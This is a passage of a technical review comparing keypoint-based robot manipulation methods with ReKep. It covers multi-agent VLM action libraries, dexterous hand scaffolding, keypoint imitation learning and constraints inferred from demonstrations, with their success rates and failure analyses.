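He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation*, keep the keypoints but remove the constraint functions. Their VLM passes the points to ready-made actions such as grasp, place, align, rotate, open and close. For example, the code for "open" already contains the path a drawer follows, so the VLM does not have to derive it.

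Qwen3-Max divides the work among up to three robots, and Qwen3-VL-Plus handles perception, chooses actions and checks results. To choose a keypoint, Qwen3-VL-Plus first finds the object, then selects a cell from a numbered grid that software lays over a close-up. For an empty space such as the middle of a cup, the prompt specifies symmetrical cells on the boundary. The model checks each action by comparing images from before and after it. OmniManip's check uses a rendered picture of the plan instead.

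The full system succeeded in 72 of 120 trials. Errors in choosing keypoints caused the most failures among the other 48, because the VLM had difficulty finding points that met the task's requirements. Errors in generating actions were the second most common cause. Sometimes the arm could not reach the requested pose, and sometimes the VLM misunderstood how the points related and supplied wrong parameters. Grasping, checking, collisions, depth noise and navigation each caused a small share of the failures.

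This order differs from ReKep's own error breakdown, in which the point tracker caused the most errors, but the two aren't comparable. He and colleagues' system locates the objects again between actions, so it has no continuous tracker that could lose a point. It also has no generated constraint functions that could contain a wrong sign, and the nearest equivalent is a wrong action parameter.

Two further tests are more directly relevant to ReKep. In one, the team replaced their grid method with ReKep's clustering and kept the rest of their system. In the other, they ran ReKep itself on the three tabletop tasks with keypoints marked by hand.

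| Task | Full system, of 20 | Same system with ReKep's clustering, of 10 | ReKep with hand-marked points, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Tidy a table | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Pour water with two robots | 11 | 0 | Not tested |
| Put a basket on a shelf | 12 | 0 | Not tested |
| Prepare food with three robots | 10 | 0 | Not tested |

The clustering test suggests that how a system proposes its points can determine whether it works at all. However, 2 successes in 60 is far below what ReKep usually achieves with the same clustering. The tasks may have been harder, or the clustered points may have been a poor fit for the ready-made actions.

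In the hand-marked test, unlike the tea and watering-can trials, a person marked the keypoints and the rest of ReKep ran as usual. ReKep still failed in 47 of 60 trials, so bad keypoint candidates can't have been its only problem. He and colleagues did not run ReKep with its own candidates on these tasks, so their test doesn't show how much the marked points helped.

He and colleagues attribute many of the stacking failures to the solver, which often returned poses that did not strictly avoid collisions. These were execution failures. On the drawer task, ReKep made no measurable progress in any trial, and they say that it could not define the end keypoints for a drawer. As shown earlier, two points on the cabinet frame would be enough to compute them. The fault lies in the functions if the people marking keypoints included such points, but if they marked only the handle, ReKep lacked points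 it needed.

Ready-made actions also have limits. For the rotate action, the VLM must choose 60, 75, 90 or 100 degrees. Even 60 degrees would nearly empty the litre teapot, while a ReKep program can at least specify 15. He and colleagues acknowledge that the action library restricts their system on more complex tasks.

### Replacing the keypoints and the plan one at a time

ReKep's comparison of generated and human-written programs changed the keypoints and the functions together. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (De Bakker, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) separated these two choices for a robot hand with fingers.

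In this system, Gemini 2.5 Flash marks keypoints in an image, and software converts them to 3D. Gemini then plans where each keypoint and the wrist should go, usually as a sequence of 20 positions. A neural network trained in simulation moves the hand and fingers so that the object's keypoints follow this plan. The system uses the plan instead of constraint functions. The plan specifies one route, whereas a ReKep constraint accepts any route that satisfies it.

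The team tested the VLM's plans with hand-specified keypoints, then the VLM's keypoints with scripted plans. Scripted plans brought success at opening a drawer close to 100 per cent, so the VLM's planning had been the main problem. Hand-specified keypoints helped most when the task was wiping with a sponge, which suggests that the VLM often marked the wrong points.

The result suggests that the weakest component may differ from task to task. A VLM may find a drawer handle easily but plan a poor movement for it, or struggle to find a sponge but plan a good movement once it has. The result doesn't show which component limits ReKep on the same tasks, because planning a route and writing a constraint require different skills.

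In 26 per cent of rollouts, the hand did not complete the planned trajectory, which De Bakker and colleagues call incomplete tracking. Some of these rollouts still succeeded, so 26 per cent is not a failure rate. The simulator supplied exact keypoint positions, so losing sight of a point was not the cause. The team could not tell whether the control network was too weak or the VLM had planned a movement that no hand could follow.

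They also attribute 5 per cent of failures to keypoint detection, and report a figure of 3 per cent for cases where the hand fully followed the plan but the task still failed. As worded, the 5 per cent is a share of failures and the 26 per cent is a share of rollouts, so they can't be added together. Keypoint detection was easier here than in ReKep because the prompt for each task named the points the VLM had to find, such as the head and handle of a hammer.

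When planning for the fridge, the VLM often reversed the axes of the room, which made the whole plan implausible. This error resembles the wrong sign in the watering-can program. Performance improved drastically when the prompt included three successful plans. ReKep's prompt describes its examples in words, so adding a few complete programs that worked might also help there.

### Hand-marked points and learned movements

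Another approach doesn't use a VLM to choose points or plan, so it has no constraint program that could contain errors. In *On the Generalization Capabilities, Design Choices and Limitations of Keypoint Imitation Learning*, Lips, Moletta and colleagues (2026) had a person mark three to six points on one reference image of each kind of object. Vision models found the same points in new images, and a policy learned the movements from 50 demonstrations per task.

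The keypoint policies succeeded in 75 per cent of 150 trials across five tasks. A policy that used ordinary colour images succeeded in 47 per cent, and one that used depth and object masks succeeded in 73 per cent, so keypoints were not clearly better than depth and masks.

The team tried three ways of finding the marked points during a movement. The three performed similarly overall but differed widely at pouring from a bottle. In that task, the system succeeded in 7 of 30 trials when it searched for each point afresh within the object's mask, 16 when it searched the whole image, and 24 when it used a dedicated tracking model, which follows points from one frame to the next.

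ReKep's tracker also searches each new image from scratch. A bottle looks different once it is tipped past horizontal, and Lips and colleagues report that current vision models struggle with large changes in orientation. A dedicated tracker might therefore reduce ReKep's pouring failures without any change to its programs. It wouldn't help with every object, since the dedicated tracker succeeded in 19 of 30 trials with a computer mouse, while each of the other methods succeeded in 27.

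### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps explicit constraints but infers them from demonstrations instead of asking a VLM. Its method, Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), assumes that a demonstrator moves the keypoints as little as possible while respecting some unknown constraints, so it treats a detour as evidence of a constraint.

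Suppose a person carries a hammer around a vase, and a point on the hammer comes no closer than 12 cm to the vase's centre. The straight path would have been shorter, so KCL can infer that the point must stay at least 12 cm away. Formally, it looks for constraints under which each demonstration meets the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a solution that no small permitted change can improve. It uses two kinds of constraint:

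ρ − ‖p − c‖² ≤ 0

σ − ((p − q) · e / ‖p − q‖)² ≤ 0

The first keeps a keypoint p at a distance of at least √ρ from the centre c of an object's mask. The second keeps the line between keypoints p and q close to one of the room's three axes, e. KCL learns ρ and σ, and can also infer where each stage of a task ends.

KCL learns its tolerances from human demonstrations, which are a better source than a VLM's guess from a photograph. It doesn't use a VLM to write constraints, so it avoids misread prompts and functions with the wrong sign. It also doesn't need anyone to mark keypoints. Qiu and colleagues report that KCL recovered constraints for tasks with several stages and outperformed the baselines in safety and success.

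Ordinary video is not enough for KCL, however, because each demonstration must include depth images and the control inputs at every step. KCL uses the control inputs to train a model of how the keypoints move, which can cover deformable objects that ReKep's rigid prediction cannot. A person must also supply the goal of each new task, because the learned distance constraint can only keep things apart and cannot require, for example, a spout to be near a cup.

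Outside simulation, KCL finds its points much as ReKep does, so it can still miss a small handle. If the keypoint and the vase's centre are each off by 1 cm, the learned distance can be off by 2 cm. KCL might also learn a restriction that the task doesn't have if the demonstrator made the detour for some other reason, such as an awkward arm position.

The learned constraints still describe only the positions of keypoints and mask centres, so they cannot represent force or hidden liquid, however good the demonstrations are. The second formula squares the direction, so it gives the same result for an upside-down hammer as for an upright one. The planner respects limits on the control inputs, but people set those limits in advance.

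Suppose a person demonstrates carrying the litre teapot, sometimes nearly full and sometimes half full. They keep the nearly full pot level but let the half-full one tilt by 20 degrees, which spills nothing. KCL uses one value of σ for all the demonstrations, and the learned constraint has to fit every one of them, so it must allow a 20-degree tilt. At that angle, the nearly full pot would spill about 300 ml.
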